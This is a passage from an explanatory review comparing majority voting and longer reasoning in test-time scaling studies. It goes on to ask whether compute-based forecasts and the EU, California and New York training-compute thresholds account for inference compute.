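s1 compared majority voting by a weaker model with long reasoning by a stronger one. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* uses the same model for both. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, forced revision helped only up to about 10,000 tokens. Majority voting raised its AIME score from 60% with two attempts, too few to settle a disagreement, to 73% with 16. Dividing each answer's votes by the logarithm of its solutions' average length, which gives shorter solutions slightly more weight, added only about one point.

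Two other studies favor voting, with reservations. In one, Ghosal and colleagues report that parallel attempts beat extended reasoning by up to 22 percentage points at a budget of 16,000 tokens. That figure matches the smallest model's results on GSM8K, where voting gained 10 points over a normal single attempt and repeated "Waits" lost 12. The comparison uses sequential scaling's worst result, with reasoning on grade-school problems extended to 40 times its usual length. Voting beat the best sequential score by about 5 points but used over 14 times as many tokens.

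Wang and colleagues found that majority voting usually beat sequential revision in reasoning models. But they ran the revisions only once because of the cost, and their prompt told the model that its previous answer was weak, which could lead it to abandon correct answers.

Their study, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Think Deep, Think Fast*, also found that Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, could not match a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, even with 256 attempts per question. The team calls this limit the "reasoning floor". It would help explain why, in s1's original comparison, voting over the original Qwen model's answers never matched s1-32B. Wang and colleagues did not test separately trained reward models, which might pick out a general-purpose model's rare correct answers.

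The main result in favor of sequential scaling comes from *The Sequential Edge*, which tested five open models on three benchmarks. With equal numbers of tokens, chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent attempts in 95.6% of configurations. This doesn't contradict the poor results for repeated "Waits", because reworking a complete earlier attempt is a different method from continuing after "Wait". It does conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues, which differences in prompts and in how each team chose the final answer may explain.

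Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) also improved on budget forcing in *Thinking Long, but Short*. Their method, Min-Seek, changes how the model stores its earlier reasoning so that it can continue past its usual context limit. In tests on two small R1 models and five reasoning tasks, with up to 100 extra rounds of thought, accuracy stayed much more stable than with budget forcing. Sequential scaling therefore does not always cause the decline that Ghosal and colleagues measured.

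Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that such results are hard to compare because researchers treat different algorithms as interchangeable ways to use one compute budget. Prompts, stopping rules and the method of choosing an answer all affect the score. For example, the Qwen model behind s1 solved 27% of the AIME24 problems in Muennighoff's tests and 13% in Wu's.

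Studies that lengthened reasoning in mathematics mostly found that a little extra can help, but that repeating "Wait" many times is a poor use of compute. Voting gives steadier gains once a model has learned to reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that no strategy was always best, but that the best strategy's score kept rising with the compute budget. They recommend majority voting over many attempts whenever compute is plentiful. They did not test budget forcing, so their results are little evidence about the effect of adding "Wait".

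The choice of tasks favors voting, because AIME answers are whole numbers and GPQA answers are single letters, both easily counted. Wang and colleagues had to leave programming out of their majority-voting tests because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Gains in mathematics may also not carry over to other subjects. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Zheng-Xin Yong, Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved mathematics in many languages, even though the models had learned to reason from English examples, but that the benefit carried over poorly to questions about cultural knowledge.

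The two approaches also work together. Each of the 16 attempts that took the R1 model to 73% was a long chain of reasoning that the model ended on its own. When answers are easy to compare, the evidence favors letting a model finish one line of reasoning and then using any remaining compute for new attempts.

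## What forecasts and legal thresholds based on training compute leave out

Muennighoff and his co-authors drew no conclusions about forecasting or regulation from s1. Others have debated what test-time scaling means for both, most prominently Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The s1 paper's numbers also have a few implications for them.

### s1 on a graph of training compute

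The EU regulates AI models partly by their training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For the fine-tuning run by Muennighoff and colleagues, this gives 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at full speed, or half that at the 50% utilization in the Commission's examples. Qwen's pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, which for Qwen's pretraining is about 40,000 times the compute of the whole fine-tuning run.

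On a graph of AIME24 scores against training compute, s1-32B would therefore sit directly above the Qwen model, at 56.7% compared with 26.7%. Generating about 50,000 of s1-32B's long answers, at about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, takes as much compute as the fine-tuning did.

This count leaves out the compute Gemini used to write the example reasoning. If, for illustration, Gemini used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 5,000 tokens for each of the 59,000 questions, that would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the fine-tuning itself. The count also leaves out the compute Google used to train Gemini.

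### From training compute to a forecast

A simple compute-based forecast has two steps. The forecaster extrapolates how much compute developers will use for training, then uses existing models to estimate how well a model trained with that much compute will perform. In episode *37* of the podcast AXRP (2024), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, discussed his estimate that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold per year. For the second step, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on two benchmarks. Newer models such as DeepSeek's R1 beat older ones with the same training compute, which Denain attributes to algorithmic progress. But R1 also reasons at length before it answers, so part of the improvement probably comes from extra test-time compute. The trend excludes o1 because Epoch had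 no estimate of its training compute.

A forecaster can account for test-time compute by comparing all models with the same amount, or by treating it as a second variable with its own growth rate. Otherwise, if test-time compute grows along with training compute, the forecaster will attribute the gains from both to training. The forecast will then be wrong once one kind of compute grows faster than the other.

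*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as similar models without reasoning would have done with ten times the training compute. If training compute grows 4.5 times per year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so a forecast from just before o1 that ignored test-time compute could have predicted those benchmark results a year and a half too late. If the jump happens only once, a forecast that treated it as the start of a steeper trend could predict later gains too early.

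Ranking models by training compute can also mislead. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

### Trading one kind of compute for the other

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed in 2023. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the rule is that a developer can use about a tenth of the training compute if it uses 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that this trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

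Ruiloba Portilla checked the rule against the scores of released models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. Each token from a smaller model also takes less compute. If developers scale parameters with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla study recommends, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, so generating 14 times the tokens takes less than five times the compute. The comparison mixes models from different companies and years, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either kind of compute.

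Whether exchanging training compute for test-time compute reduces total compute depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer can train with a tenth of the compute if every answer then takes ten times as much. The developer saves 90% of the training compute but adds nine times the original test-time compute, so the total falls only if users' queries would otherwise have taken less than a tenth of the original training compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from early 2025, cites an Epoch analysis suggesting that leading labs would use similar amounts of compute for training and for answering queries. The exchange would greatly increase those labs' total compute, but it could save a lot for somebody with a handful of hard questions.

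A developer who knows how people will use a model can also train it differently from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss (lower is better), $k$ is the number of attempts per question, and $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to data. The team then looks for the lowest loss subject to a training budget, $6ND \le C_{\text{train}}$, and a test-time budget per token of output, $2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$. The second limit favors small models, which can make more attempts. A budget of 140 billion FLOP allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten by a model with 7 billion. If the large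 model solves a problem half the time and the small one 10% of the time, at least one of the small model's ten attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models and found, then confirmed by training such models, that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For forecasting, this means that two models with the same training compute can swap ranks when given many attempts instead of one. However, all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP of recent systems. They also count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when someone can recognize the right answer. Majority voting would usually fail in the example above, since nine in ten attempts are wrong.

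### Ord's case that most recent gains come from inference

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate what reinforcement learning adds at a fixed answer length from what longer answers add. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its base. He drew a line relating the reasoning model's score to the logarithm of its token count and read off the score at the base model's token count. He attributed the gap between that score and the base model's actual score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

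| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord concludes that most of the gain comes with a cost for every answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he adds that growth in pretraining has also stalled, and that AI progress will therefore be slower than many people expect.

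The shares depend on how one divides the joint effect of training and inference. The base model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because, as Ord says, reinforcement learning made the extra length useful. Crediting those points to inference is reasonable for predicting the cost of an answer, but it doesn't show that training mattered little. The gain from s1's fine-tuning is just as hard to divide. Ord's figures also come from only one pair of models. And developers can use a model's successful long answers to train the next model to reach the same answers directly, which replaces a cost per answer with a one-time training cost.

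The disagreement matters more for forecasts that start from measured performance instead of compute. A popular measure is a model's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR estimates. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth this fast may mean progress depends less on scaling up compute than people thought. If so, the slowdown some forecasters expect around 2030, when buying ever more chips becomes too expensive, might matter less.

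The trend could also hide rising costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a 2025 METR chart to divide the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human engineer. o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon. If such costs rise faster than horizons, the best models will be able to do long tasks before anyone can afford to use them for those tasks.

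Longer tasks also take more tokens, though, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates that effect from inference scaling. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does a two-hour task for $6. The cost has doubled, but it is the same fraction of what a person would charge. AI gets closer to being uneconomical only if that fraction rises. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 kept the fraction about constant, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't test it.

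Ord's cost figures are weak evidence that costs are rising faster than ability. He warns that the prices for o3 and GPT-5 may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from o1's. The chart also shows the budget allowed for each task, and a model can finish many tasks for much less. His question is still a good one for anyone who extrapolates time horizons. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein also discussed running costs as an explanation for progress.

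### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines, which interpret the Act but don't bind providers, use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help determine whether a model that generates language or turns text into images or video counts as general-purpose.

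California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
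|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data are public | Not specified |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Not specified |
| Answering users' queries | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Under the EU guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the test-time compute for all 100. The same computation doesn't count when it produces an answer for a customer.

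Neither law would have imposed duties on Muennighoff's team for s1. Qwen's pretraining compute is above the EU's lower threshold but only about a third of the higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, people who modify someone else's model generally become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 50,000 times what the s1 run used. The team published its synthetic data, and the guidelines exclude the compute used to train Gemini. California's threshold is almost 30 times the combined training compute of Qwen and s1.

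The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, whereas s1's training run cost about $20. The governor signed the act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that moved it closer to California's law.

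### Whether test-time scaling undermines the thresholds

In his original essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord warned that heavy use of inference could "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. By October 2025, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he wrote only that it complicates those thresholds. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much test-time compute to match the performance of one trained with 10²⁷. Only the latter would exceed the EU's and California's thresholds.

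Ord's example uses four more orders of magnitude of test-time compute to save three of training compute, almost the same ratio that Ruiloba Portilla reports. They disagree about whether developers can keep substituting one for the other at that ratio over such a wide range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off in every half-year period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Ord agrees that gains often level off, but expects companies to keep raising the point at which they do. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support Ord, since the number of tokens that models can use productively has generally grown.

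Someone with only a few questions could afford far more reasoning on each. Ten thousand times s1's usual reasoning would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per question, or less than an hour and a half on one H100 at peak speed. Real text generation is much less efficient, but even at 1% of peak speed each question would cost only a few hundred dollars. s1 can't make use of that much compute because its score flattened after a handful of "Waits". Better methods might remove that limit, and someone trying to build a weapon may need only a few good answers.

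Supplying that much reasoning to millions of people is harder. As Ord points out, if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That limits how quickly such a model could affect society, but the protection may not last. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $40 a year later.

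The best defense of thresholds is that regulators use them only as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute should identify models for closer scrutiny but should not by itself determine which safeguards they need. The Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Strong base models also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those with the most training compute.

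s1 is weak evidence against such a filter. The EU's line is meant to find models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and s1 was well behind o1. Budget forcing also added only 7 of its 30 points. The larger gap in the rules concerns distillation, because a small team can add much of a strong model's reasoning style to an existing model with almost no training compute of its own. Large-scale reinforcement learning is easier to catch. By Ord's estimate, xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, enough by itself to exceed the EU's line ten times over.

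### Alternatives to a single compute threshold

Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, for example 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, while keeping 10²⁶ for the rest. Under that rule, a $20 fine-tuning run would turn Qwen2.5-32B from an exempt model into a regulated one. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the duties fall on Alibaba, which didn't do the fine-tuning, or on a university team that could hardly meet them. A limit on post-training compute would avoid this problem but would not cover s1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, has proposed prohibiting post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, which is 4,000 times the compute of the s1 run.

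Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does, and the AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. But the result depends on how much test-time compute the testers allow. A model can fail a dangerous task at 8,000 tokens and succeed with 100 attempts, so regulators who base a rule on tests have to specify a budget and a method, and update both as methods improve. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. Tests also happen only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it internally.

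Rules for developers instead of models would cover that internal use better. If a company uses heavy inference to train ever stronger models and doesn't release them, regulators may not learn about them in time, and Ord sees this as a reason to consider regulating companies as a whole. A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts academic groups like Muennighoff's, but revenue doesn't measure danger, and a well-funded startup can train a powerful model before it earns much. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with both large revenue and a model above the compute threshold, so the law can miss such startups as well as having the gap Ord describes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late changes to the bill raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney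 general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The legislature will therefore have to change the 10²⁶ threshold itself if test-time scaling makes it the wrong number.
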